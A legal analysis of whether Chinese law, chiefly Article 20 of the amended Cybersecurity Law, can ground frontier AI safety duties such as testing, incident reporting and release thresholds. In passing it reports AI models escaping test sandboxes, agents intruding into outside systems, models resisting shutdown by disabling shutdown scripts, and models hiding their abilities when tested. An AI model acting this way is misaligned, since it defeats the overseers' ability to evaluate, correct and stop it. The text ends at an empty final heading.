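# Legal bases for frontier AI safety duties in Chinese law, including the 2025 Cybersecurity Law amendment

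## The duties in question and the Chinese rules that might hold them

China regulates artificial intelligence through a scattered body of laws, ministry rules and technical standards. *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists more than a dozen separate texts, most of them about one kind of service or one technique. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that in early November 2026 the country still had no national statute devoted to AI, though a planning official had just promised faster work on one. So whether a Chinese developer has a legal duty to keep a dangerous model off the market depends on texts that legislators and ministries wrote mostly for other purposes.

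The developers concerned build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Chinese firms include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.AI, which makes GLM. Both have released open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model acquired in training) and run the models on their own machines.

Most of China's binding AI rules so far are content controls, which restrict what information people may produce or spread. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, for example, prohibit using these services to generate content that endangers the socialist system. Generating an essay that calls for the end of Communist Party rule would be a clear violation. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of the country's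 binding AI regulation and treat privacy, discrimination and effects on labour as secondary.

Capability risk is the danger from what a model can do, whether or not the text it produces is legal. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in which the British government's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This matters even if the model wrote nothing unlawful, because a model that can leave one test environment may be able to leave others.

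Content controls can reduce some capability risks. A recipe for a nerve agent is probably unlawful text as well as a sign of a dangerous capability, so a strict content filter would stop some misuse. But it would not prevent a thief from copying the weights or a model from disabling the script meant to shut it down.

### Five safety duties

People who worry about capability risk usually want developers to do some or all of the following.

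1. Test for dangerous capabilities before release. The developer measures whether the model gives real help to someone who wants to make a pathogen or break into a power grid, and does so before outsiders get access.
2. Secure the model weights. Whoever steals the weights has the whole model and can train its safeguards away. Once a developer has published the weights there is little left to guard, so for open-weight models nearly everything turns on the decision to publish.
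3. Report serious incidents to a regulator. The Kimi K3 episode would be a candidate. So would the intrusion of July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which Reuters attributes to escaped OpenAI agents.
4. Keep human control over agents, the AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. In practice this means that a person can see what the agent is doing, block a step and switch the agent off.
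5. Stop a release when the risk is too high. This needs a threshold, and somebody with the authority to apply it.

The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 frontier AI statute already impose some of these duties, incident reporting among them.

These duties are already familiar in Chinese policy documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, an official catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures issued in a new version every September since 2024, covers a good part of them. According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2025 version calls for a system of AI safety assessment, for keeping data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets, and for "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The 2026 version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), lists the theft of weights as a risk. The difficulty is the legal standing of such documents.

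### How Chinese rules rank

The Legislation Law, last amended in March 2023, sets the rank of China's legal rules. It is available in English as China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023). Laws rank below the constitution, and in Chinese usage only an act of the National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee is a law. The full Congress meets once a year and makes the basic laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions. The Standing Committee meets during the rest of the year and makes most other laws. It passed the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, and it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026.

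Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that in one session in November 2026, the Committee adopted new laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, revised the Water Law, and amended 15 other laws by a single decision. President Xi Jinping then signed the orders promulgating them. The only AI item Xinhua mentioned was the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

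Administrative regulations come next. The State Council, China's cabinet, makes them, and they prevail over anything a single ministry issues. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The opening line of their notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), cites the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's administrative regulations on importing and exporting technology. Ministries cite laws and regulations like these because their own powers come from them.

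Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which are binding. These include the 2023 Interim Measures, China's most important text on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other bodies. No legislature voted on the Measures, though English-language commentary often treats them as "China's AI law". A departmental rule, unlike a law, may add to a company's obligations only where a law or a State Council text provides grounds. All departmental rules have equal authority, each within its own department's field. Where a subject crosses several fields, the departments must either write a joint rule or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation.

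A document's title is a poor guide to its legal rank, because "Measures" can be a departmental rule or something weaker. The way it was issued is a better sign, since a departmental rule takes effect through an order that the head of the department signs. The labels are easily confused. For example, DLA Piper places the Trial Measures on AI ethics review, which the industry ministry and ten other departments issued in April 2026, among China's AI laws and regulations, but calls them "guidelines" in the next sentence.

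The Legislation Law's ranking does not include technical standards. A separate statute, the Standardization Law, requires companies to follow mandatory national standards (prefix GB) but not recommended ones (GB/T). China has a mandatory standard on how to label AI-generated content. Its standard on the basic security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is only recommended, although it covers model security and much else that is closer to the five duties than labeling is. According to DLA Piper, it also gives guidance on the filings that a provider may have to make before offering a service to the public. A developer that has to make these filings would therefore be unwise to treat the standard as optional.

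Guidance documents (frameworks, opinions, guidelines and plans) rank lowest. They can be very specific without creating any duty or penalty for a company.

| Rank | Who makes it | Main texts |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law; Data Security Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Regulations on technology import and export |
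| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, alone or jointly | 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI; provisions on deep synthesis (synthetic media) and on recommendation algorithms |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Labelling method for AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Basic security requirements for generative AI services |
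| Guidance document | Any official body | AI Safety Governance Framework; 2026 guidelines on AI agents |

Further down the table, the texts have less legal force but are more specific about AI. The two laws are about networks and data, and together they contain one article on AI. Rules written wholly for AI begin at the third rank and deal largely with content. Loss of control appears by name in the last row.

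### The agencies

The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer describe as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Its constitutional position is unusual because it is also the office of a Communist Party commission and sits on the Party's organisation chart. It was once unclear whether bodies of this kind could make binding rules. NPC Observer's *Amendments to China’s “Statutory Constitution” of Lawmaking* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity, which got its rulemaking power from the Cryptography Law. The 2023 amendment of the Legislation Law settled the question by adding bodies "prescribed by law" to those that may issue departmental rules.

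Two ministries matter nearly as much as the CAC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecommunications and the software industry, and the Ministry of Public Security runs the police, including those who investigate network crime. Both joined the CAC in issuing the Interim Measures. No agency has sole charge of AI, so a duty such as incident reporting could in principle come from any of the three, or from all of them jointly.

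National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts the GB and GB/T standards on cybersecurity and AI and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. It works under the CAC's guidance and draws on research institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. According to the AI Safety in China newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the committee recently set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on agent security. Most of the report concerns everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also includes some measures for intervening in a running system.

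### What officials say about loss of control

For at least two years, Chinese officials have openly discussed the possibility that AI will escape human control. Reuters traces the theme to the first version of the framework, in September 2024. Its drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. A year later they added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first, and they made preventing loss of control a governance principle. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

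More senior officials then adopted this language. In July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay warning that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen's list of six principal risks also included a threat to the security of the political regime. Officials evidently see capability risk as closely related to the Party's older concern with political security.

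TC260 released the third version of the framework the day after Chen's essay came out, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The 2024 drafters had written about a hypothetical future, but TC260 now cited industry reports of models that had refused to stop after a shutdown command and disabled the shutdown script, models that had hidden their abilities when they detected a test, and models that had broken out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems to improve a test score. The committee also warned that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control.

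Analysts disagree about how much weight to give all this. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, in contrast to the American debate about threats to humanity. Sheehan and Singer think that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric, but they take the framework's technical detail as a sign that concern about risk is becoming more than symbolic.

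Hardly any of these statements bind a company. A speech by Xi sets a direction for ministries but gives a court nothing to apply. The framework is guidance. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said on state television that it is not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (interview reprinted in 华侨网, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). That gives the framework real influence, but a regulator who wanted to punish a developer would still have to name a provision of a binding text that the developer had broken.

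News reports can make non-binding guidelines sound binding. Reuters wrote that the guidelines on agents, which the CAC, MIIT and the state planning commission issued in May 2026, "require" developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. But a developer who ignored the guidelines would be in breach only if a law, regulation, departmental rule or mandatory standard imposed the same duty.

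One recent case does link the language of control to an actual obligation. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) quote a commerce ministry spokesperson who justified the October export proposals partly by the need to keep AI under human control. Exporters of the listed technologies had to start registering immediately. But the obligation applies to sending technology abroad, so it doesn't require a developer to register a model released to users inside China.

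Guidance in China can also become binding quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by September 2025 some of those standards were in force. Sheehan and Singer cite this as evidence that China will probably make such documents binding much faster than the United States does. They may well be right about the speed, but the standards they cite are on labelling AI-generated content, so the first part of the framework to become binding was content control. On outside testing, which is much closer to the first of the five duties, Reuters found that Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties and envisage outside evaluation bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models, but that falls short of requiring outside tests.

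## How to tell whether a provision can be enforced

Many articles in Chinese laws cannot be enforced against a developer, even though the laws are binding. Some describe what the state intends to do, some apply to a different kind of company, and some have no penalty. The five questions below, asked in order, help identify the articles that could be the basis for a safety duty.

1. Whom does the provision bind?
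2. What act does it require or forbid?
3. Does the risk fall within the law's own definitions?
4. Which penalty article cites it?
5. Which agency may fill in the detail?

An article that binds no company can't be a safety duty by itself, but it may give an agency the power to create one, so it's still worth checking for that power.

### The questions applied to the Cybersecurity Law

The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) places most of its duties on "network operators". Article 76 defines these as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services, and defines a network as more or less any system of computers that processes information. A company that trains a model on its own computers and sells access to it online almost certainly qualifies. Other articles bind far fewer companies. Article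 40, for example, requires a yearly security test, which sounds close to what people want from AI developers, but only of operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. A developer would have to comply only if the authorities classified it as one of these operators.

The required act must be specific enough for an inspector to check. The Legislation Law requires legal provisions to be "explicit, specific, issue-targeted and enforceable" (China Daily translation), but many are not. Article 10 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to observe business ethics and fulfil their responsibility to society. It binds the right companies, but it is too vague for anyone to identify when a developer has broken it. Article 27 requires network operators to draw up an emergency plan and, when an incident occurs, activate the plan and report to the authorities.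 An inspector can check whether the plan exists and whether the report arrived.

The law's definitions can exclude a risk that the wording of a duty seems to cover. The law defines "cybersecurity" as the ability to keep networks running reliably by preventing attacks, intrusions, illegal use and accidents, and to protect the integrity, secrecy and availability of their data. Theft of model weights fits easily, since weights are data stored on a network. A model that explains how to make a pathogen more infectious is a much harder case, because the network is working as designed and no data has leaked. A regulator could call this "illegal use" of the network. But the phrase appears in a list of things that disrupt networks, and I expect a developer's lawyers to argue that it therefore doesn't cover this case.

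A Chinese law usually sets out duties first and penalties near the end, in a chapter whose articles list by number the duties they enforce. In the Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 cites Article 27, so a company that fails to report an incident risks a fine. No penalty article cites Article 10, or Article 11, which contains a general duty to take technical measures for security, so an agency that wants to fine a developer has to rely on another provision. These duties still have some force, because Article 75 makes violators liable to the people they harm and Article 70 provides for violations to go on public credit records.

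Small differences in wording can determine whether an agency may add duties. Article 23 lists the basic security duties of network operators and ends with "other obligations prescribed by laws and administrative regulations". A departmental rule is neither, so the State Council can use this clause to add a duty but the CAC cannot. Article 27 requires operators to report incidents "in accordance with regulations", a looser phrase that can also cover a ministry's own reporting rules.

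### What an agency may do by its own rule

Article 91 of the Legislation Law bars a department from adding to companies' obligations or enlarging its own powers without grounds in a law or a State Council administrative regulation, decision or order. The article doesn't settle how specific those grounds must be, and the outcome of a dispute over a new AI rule would probably depend on that. Departments must file their rules with the State Council within 30 days, and the State Council can change or annul any rule it finds inappropriate.

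Article 13 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) sets tighter limits on the penalties in departmental rules. If a law or administrative regulation already penalises some conduct, a departmental rule may add detail but must keep to the same conduct, kinds of penalty and range of fines. If no law or administrative regulation exists on the matter, the rule may create only a warning, a circulated notice of criticism, or a fine up to a limit set by the State Council.

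The State Council set that limit at RMB 100,000 (about $15,000) in its 2021 notice on the Administrative Penalty Law. The limit rises to RMB 200,000 where the violation concerns people's life and health or financial safety and has had harmful consequences. A ministry needs the State Council's approval to set a larger fine. Even a smaller fine requires an urgent administrative need and may not exceed what laws and administrative regulations impose for similar violations. Under the State Council's 2024 opinions on fines, a ministry also may not add a fine where a law penalises conduct only in other ways.

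The condition about harmful consequences fits frontier AI poorly. A developer might skip its tests for dangerous capabilities and release a model that has so far hurt nobody. Under a departmental rule not backed by a law, the fine would be at most RMB 100,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model.

An agency can't avoid these limits by calling a penalty something else. The Administrative Penalty Law counts suspension of business, closure and restrictions on business activity as penalties, and the 2021 notice forbids drafters to disguise penalties as other management measures. A CAC rule that punished a developer by shutting its service for six months would therefore need a basis in a law or administrative regulation. The Administrative Penalty Law does not list orders to correct a violation as penalties.

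Several other parts of the Administrative Penalty Law would affect AI cases:

- An agency cannot punish anyone under an unpublished provision. This would be a problem for a government that wanted to keep its thresholds for, say, knowledge of biological weapons secret.
- A company that can prove it was not at fault escapes punishment, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. A developer that tested carefully and still missed a dangerous capability might rely on this.
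- A penalty without a legal basis is invalid, and the company can seek administrative review or sue.

Agencies have less power to create licences than to set fines. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019) defines licensing as permission to carry out a specific activity, which an agency grants on application after an examination. A law can create a licence. Where no law exists, an administrative regulation can do so, and where necessary the State Council can create one by decision. Provinces have limited powers to create licences, including temporary ones. A departmental rule can only specify how to implement a licence that a higher-ranking text has created.

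Under Article 17, no other regulatory document may create a licence. English readers can easily miss this restriction, because one bilingual edition of the 2019 text translates the article as if it exempted other documents from needing a licence. The older translation of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Administrative Licensing Law of the People's Republic of China* (2003) follows the Chinese text.

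### An example: a licence for large training runs

Suppose the CAC wants to require developers to obtain a licence before any training run above a certain amount of computing power, and to fine violators RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million).

The CAC cannot create the licence through a departmental rule. Issuing the rule jointly with the industry ministry and the police would not help, because a joint rule is still a departmental rule. The quickest lawful route is a State Council decision, but unless the licence is temporary, the State Council must then promptly propose a law or make an administrative regulation.

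Frontier AI is probably suitable for licensing, since the Administrative Licensing Law permits licences for activities that directly affect national security or public safety. Opponents could cite Article 13, under which a licence may be unnecessary if supervision after the event can solve the problem. Supporters could reply that nobody can recall model weights once they have been stolen or published. That reply seems strong, though it supports licensing release at least as well as licensing training.

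The text that created the licence would have to name the licensing agency and set the conditions, procedure and time limits. By default, an agency has 20 days to decide on an application and can extend this by 10. The drafters might well want to allow longer, because the model would not exist yet and officials would be judging plans for security and testing. Once the licence existed, the CAC could specify in its own rule how developers should measure computing power and which documents they must submit, but it could not add a second licence for releasing the finished model.

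The RMB 10 million fine is a hundred times the ordinary ceiling for departmental rules. The Cybersecurity Law's highest fine is also RMB 10 million, but the CAC could not apply it here, because the law reserves it for listed violations with exceptionally severe consequences. The State Council could set the fine in an administrative regulation, which can create any administrative penalty except those that restrict personal freedom. But here too, if a law already penalises the same conduct, the regulation must stay within that law's range of penalties.

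| Part of the scheme | Could the CAC do it alone? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before a large training run | No | Law, administrative regulation or State Council decision |
| Method of measuring computing power; application documents | Yes, once the licence exists | Departmental rule |
| Fine of RMB 10 million | No | Law or administrative regulation, or State Council approval for a fine above the ceiling |
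| Suspension of business as a punishment | No | Law or administrative regulation |
| Detention of managers | No | Law |

The CAC might instead require developers to notify it before training. If a developer could start without waiting for an answer, this would not be a licence, but it would still be a new obligation and need a legal basis in a higher-ranking text. If officials could delay the training run by declining to accept the notification, the duty would in effect be a licence. The same problem arises with the filings for public generative AI services.

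### Power to make rules and political support

An article that authorises rule-making specifies who writes the rules and what they cover. Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law, for example, requires operators of critical information infrastructure to pass a security assessment before sending important data abroad, under measures that the CAC formulates with other departments. Article 33 leaves the scope of critical information infrastructure to the State Council. Under Article 25, certain network equipment must pass certification or testing before sale, and the CAC and other departments publish the catalogue of that equipment. If a similar article covered AI models, an agency could extend the testing duty to a new type of model by adding it to the catalogue.

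Under Article 20, the new article on AI, the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". The article assigns no agency to write rules and imposes no duties on companies, so it is a declaratory provision. A ministry could cite it at the head of a new rule, which might help persuade other ministries or the State Council that the rule is in line with national policy.

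It seems better to read Article 20 strictly, as giving political support but no power to impose duties. One could argue for a broader reading, since the state can hardly supervise AI unless developers submit to supervision. But on that reasoning almost any policy statement would be grounds for new obligations, and Article 91 of the Legislation Law would not restrain anyone.

### Compliance without a clear legal basis

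People who have watched Chinese regulators at work may find this approach too legalistic. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened its first cybersecurity review in July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi had raised $4.4 billion in New York. The CAC cited unspecified data and national security risks, stopped DiDi from registering new users, and soon ordered the removal of its apps. The Cybersecurity Law's article on security reviews covers purchases by operators of critical information infrastructure, not share listings.

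Regulators also use interviews, in which officials summon the head of a company and explain what they want changed. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law lets authorities at provincial level or above call in a network operator for an interview when they find a relatively significant security risk, and the operator must take the measures they require. No penalty article cites Article 58, but a company that depends on the same officials for its next approval has good reason to comply. The State Council's 2024 opinions encourage agencies to use persuasion and interviews, and advise against creating fines where softer methods would work.

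The formal route is also slow. According to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page that tracks the law's history, the Party office that doubles as the CAC was a principal drafter of the 2025 amendment. The office first consulted the public in September 2022, and the amendment passed in October 2025. An agency worried about a model due for release next month will probably contact the developer informally instead.

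The counter-view is right about what the CAC can get a company to do in an emergency, but it is less convincing as an account of Chinese regulation in general, because the central government polices the limits on fines. Yang (2024), in *Nation to standardize levels of fines*, reported that ministries had cleaned up 604 regulations to improve the business environment. Broad discretion also causes problems for regulated companies. Bloomberg Law's *Xi's Competing Priorities Strain China's Powerful Tech Regulator* (2024) drew on interviews with more than a dozen executives, consultants and lawyers, and described confusion as the CAC's responsibilities became too much for some of its staff.

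Informal pressure also suits some safety duties better than others. It could stop a release that officials already know about and fear. It is a poor way to get developers to test every model or report every serious incident, because officials have to learn of a danger before they can summon anyone to discuss it. A developer that finds its model copying itself to another server can keep quiet if it has no clear duty to report this.

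## Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, the new provision on AI

Article 20 has two paragraphs, each one sentence long. The first commits the state to five actions on AI. The second commits it to supporting new ways of managing cybersecurity, including the use of AI to protect networks. Neither paragraph mentions developers, service providers or network operators.

### The text, clause by clause

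Under Article 20, the state supports basic research in AI and the development of key technologies, of which the article names only algorithms. The article sets no conditions on this support, so a ministry could cite it when funding either research on keeping AI agents under control or the development of larger models.

Under the next clause, the state is to build up training data and computing power as infrastructure. This will probably lead to more capable frontier models. An agency could not use the clause to require safety tests above a certain amount of computing power, because the clause concerns the supply of computing power and gives nobody a right to ask how a company uses it.

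Under Article 20, the state also improves ethical norms for AI. The Trial Measures on AI ethics review of April 2026 are an example. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Han Kun, describes them as turning abstract ethical principles into procedural requirements that officials can check. But those requirements come from the Measures, not from Article 20. A better code of conduct with no legal force would also count as an improvement in ethical norms.

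The fourth clause matters most for safety. It commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring and assessment, and security supervision. This wording is broad enough to cover at least two of the five safety duties, since testing a model for dangerous capabilities is a form of risk assessment and incident reporting is a form of monitoring. But it doesn't specify who does the monitoring, which risks count, or whether anyone has to assess a model before its release, so the state could fulfil the clause by increasing a government laboratory's budget.

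The first paragraph ends with the promotion of AI's application and "healthy development", a stock phrase in Chinese policy that covers regulation as well as growth. Wang Xiang, the spokesman for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, spoke of healthy and orderly development that is beneficial, safe and equitable when he explained the amendment, according to China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by* (2025).

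Most of the second paragraph of Article 20 comes from the 2016 law, which already supported new methods of cybersecurity management and the use of new network technologies in the second paragraph of its Article 18. The amendment deleted that paragraph and put a version mentioning AI into Article 20. AI appears in the new version only as a tool for defenders. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy on AI safety, pointed out in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the new article does not directly address the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

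### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

English versions of the fourth clause differ in their use of "security" and "safety". The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has "security supervision". Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* has "safety supervision", and AI Safety in China gives both words, separated by a slash. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law to better promote, regulate* (2025) uses both in one sentence, with "security" for the risk monitoring and "safety" for the regulation.

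The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety". English-speaking AI researchers usually use "security" for protection against people who attack or steal a system, and "safety" for preventing harm from the system itself. To them, "security supervision" therefore suggests hackers and leaked data, while "safety supervision" suggests models that escape control. Because *anquan* covers both, neither translation shows whether lawmakers were thinking about loss of control.

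A Chinese lawyer would have to decide whether *anquan* has the same scope in Article 20 as in the law's title. The law defines only *wangluo anquan* (literally "network *anquan*"), in terms of keeping networks running and data intact. Article 20 uses *anquan* without *wangluo* and does not qualify the "risk" that the state monitors. On this wording, a model that helps someone make a pathogen could present an AI risk under Article 20, even though it probably presents no cybersecurity risk under the law's definition.

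A developer could reply that Article 2 limits the whole law to the building, running and use of networks and the supervision of cybersecurity. The wider reading seems more natural, since the clause also covers AI ethics and computing power, which go well beyond the protection of networks. But the choice between the readings makes little practical difference while the clause imposes no duties on companies.

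### How the article entered the law

The amendment was originally about penalties. According to Mayer Brown's *China Proposes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law* (2025), the CAC's draft of 28 March 2025 was meant to align fines with those in the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The bill that went to the Standing Committee for its first reading in September mirrored that draft, as MLex's *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025) noted. The official summary in Xinhua's *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025) covered legal liability and consistency with other laws, and did not mention AI.

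The AI provision entered the draft between the first and second readings. The Congress's Constitution and Law Committee, which reviews bills, gave the reasons in a report of 24 October that Geopolitechs translated. Some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to the rapid development of AI by supporting innovation, strengthening infrastructure and preventing risks. Article 20 gives the CAC no rule-making powers over AI, though the agency probably had a chance to ask for them, because its officials attended the committee's article-by-article review on 28 September.

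Wang Xiang presented the new article to the press on 23 October. CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025) quotes him calling it a "provision of principle" (原则性规定). He also described the amendment as a "small incision" into the rules on liability that would also respond to the needs of AI governance. Xinhua's report on the second reading, which began the next day, gives a sense of the pressure on lawmakers by noting that China had 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, twice as many as six months before.

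The wording changed once more before the vote.

| Committee's proposal, 24 October | Adopted text, 28 October |
|---|---|
| strengthen *anquan* risk monitoring and assessment | strengthen risk monitoring and assessment |
| innovate in and strengthen AI *anquan* supervision | strengthen *anquan* supervision |
| promote the healthy development of AI | promote the application and healthy development of AI |

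Much of this may only tidy the wording. But the first change, if it has any effect, widens the range of risks for the state to monitor, the second removes a hint that new forms of supervision were coming, and the third slightly strengthens the emphasis on deployment. English readers can easily come across the superseded wording, because the introduction to the Geopolitechs translation quotes it as the amended law, and the adopted text appears only further down.

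The Standing Committee adopted the amendment on 28 October 2025, and NPC Observer lists a presidential order of the same date. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026.

Plans for a general AI law had stalled by then. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reports that the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee, while the 2025 plan mentioned only "legislative work" on AI's healthy development. Caixin Global saw the new article as part of a shift towards putting AI provisions into existing laws. That shift may be temporary, since the State Council's 2026 plan again called for comprehensive legislation.

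### What the article requires, and of whom

Article 20 does badly on the five questions for finding an enforceable duty. It binds the state but doesn't specify which part. Its verbs are "support", "advance", "improve", "strengthen" and "promote", and it would be hard to prove that the state had failed to do any of these things. The wording of the fourth clause suggests that the risks it covers may be broad, but the law doesn't define AI, and the article doesn't distinguish frontier models from simpler systems such as spam filters.

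No penalty article cites Article 20. The penalty articles that the amendment rewrote attach fines to violations of Articles 23, 25, 27 and several others, all outside Article 20's chapter. The amendment also raised the maximum fine to RMB 10 million, but a developer can't incur that fine under Article 20, because the article imposes no duties on developers. This is easy to miss because commentators often describe the two changes together.

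The article's placement in Chapter II, "Support and Promotion of Cybersecurity", supports the same reading. In that chapter, Article 19 encourages technology for protecting data and Article 21 has governments run public education campaigns. The detailed security duties of network operators start in Chapter III.

Article 20 does not name an agency to work out the details, although the drafters could have done so even in a chapter of this kind. Article 16, in the same chapter, directs the State Council's standardisation department and other departments to organise national standards on cybersecurity management and on the security of network products and services.

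### A policy signal or a legal foundation

In its newsletter, Concordia AI concludes that the article is mainly a policy signal and finds no new binding obligations for AI developers. It relies on the heading of Chapter II and on the chapter's description of general actions by the state. The Library of Congress seems to have taken a similar view. Its summary, *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), describes Article 20 as a declaration of state support for research, infrastructure and AI-assisted cyber defence, and omits the clause on risk and supervision.

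Other lawyers see more significance in the article. According to the AI-generated digest that Caixin Global publishes beside its report, Zhang Yanlai, director of Zhejiang Kenting Law Firm, said the article provides a legal foundation for future AI safety regulations. Zhang also thought it practical to add AI clauses to existing laws while a comprehensive law was not ready. The international law firm Linklaters reads the amendment as an attempt to introduce "stronger guardrails".

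Chinese commentary since January 2026 has mostly described Article 20 as a legal foundation. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily, in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), that the article already gives a "solid legal basis" for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. Fang Yu, a deputy head of the Internet Society of China's committee on data security and governance, wrote in *统筹发展和安全 立法积极回应技术变革* (2026) that the article sets the legal boundaries of AI governance and represents the basic approach China will take to AI risk. Xinhua wrote in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) that the amended law brings AI into the national legal system for cybersecurity, and connected this with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

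Zou Xuegeng (2026), who teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues more precisely in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* that the article confirms in statute the governance experience previously scattered across departmental rules. Those rules, including the 2023 Interim Measures, had already adopted the principle of giving equal weight to development and security. Zou's account fairly describes what happened to the principle, but the article did not write the specific duties in those rules into statute. Zou's examples of what AI companies must do come from a Supreme People's Court opinion of September 2026 and the measures on labelling AI-generated content.

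Zhi's interview is another reason not to read much into the words "solid legal basis". Zhi recommends that the systems for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment be raised from departmental rules to a higher legal rank over the next three to five years. That recommendation would make little sense if Article 20 had already given those systems a full basis in statute.

Officials have been more reserved. In January an official of the CAC's cyber law bureau told People's Daily, in *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), that the amendment sets out measures to support AI along with provisions on its security. The official did not say that companies had acquired new duties. The legal scholar Zhao Peng told the newspaper that the change reflects a wish to encourage innovation while helping AI fit smoothly into society. The article's two cases involved an app that collected data it didn't need and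 a telecoms operator that bid for a contract with uncertified equipment, and neither was about AI.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "foundation". Zhang is referring to future regulations and Concordia AI is referring to existing duties, so both can be right. They would conflict only if "foundation" meant that a ministry could impose a new duty on developers by citing Article 20 alone.

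The best argument for such a power combines three articles. Article 20 commits the state to stronger supervision of AI. Article 9 makes the CAC and other departments responsible for supervising cybersecurity. Article 10 requires network operators to accept government supervision. On this argument, a developer that refused to hand over its test results would be refusing supervision that the state must strengthen.

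This argument is better than relying on Article 20 alone, but it probably doesn't establish a wholly new duty. Article 9 has the departments act within their existing duties and in accordance with laws and administrative regulations, so their powers must come from elsewhere. Article 10 requires operators to accept supervision, but it doesn't require them to do whatever a supervisor thinks useful. Article 20 can also have an effect without an implied duty on companies, since the state can monitor AI risks with its own staff and money.

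### What a citation of Article 20 could add

Suppose the CAC issued a departmental rule requiring developers to protect their model weights against theft and to test, before release, whether a model helps people make pathogens.

The CAC would hardly need Article 20 to require developers to protect model weights. Article 23 already obliges network operators to prevent the theft of network data, and a fine applies to those who don't. A rule specifying how to protect weights could cite Article 23 as its basis.

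Article 20 could matter for the pathogen test, because the older articles on network security cover pathogen risk poorly, if at all, and no other article in the law mentions AI risk. If the State Council or a court accepted Article 20 as sufficient grounds, the CAC could impose a testing duty that the older articles do not support. Under the strict reading, Article 20 provides only political support and could not be the basis for such a duty.

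Even with a favourable ruling, the duty would be weak, because Article 20 sets no fine of its own. The CAC would have to rely on the small fines that departments can create themselves.

### The rules of 2026

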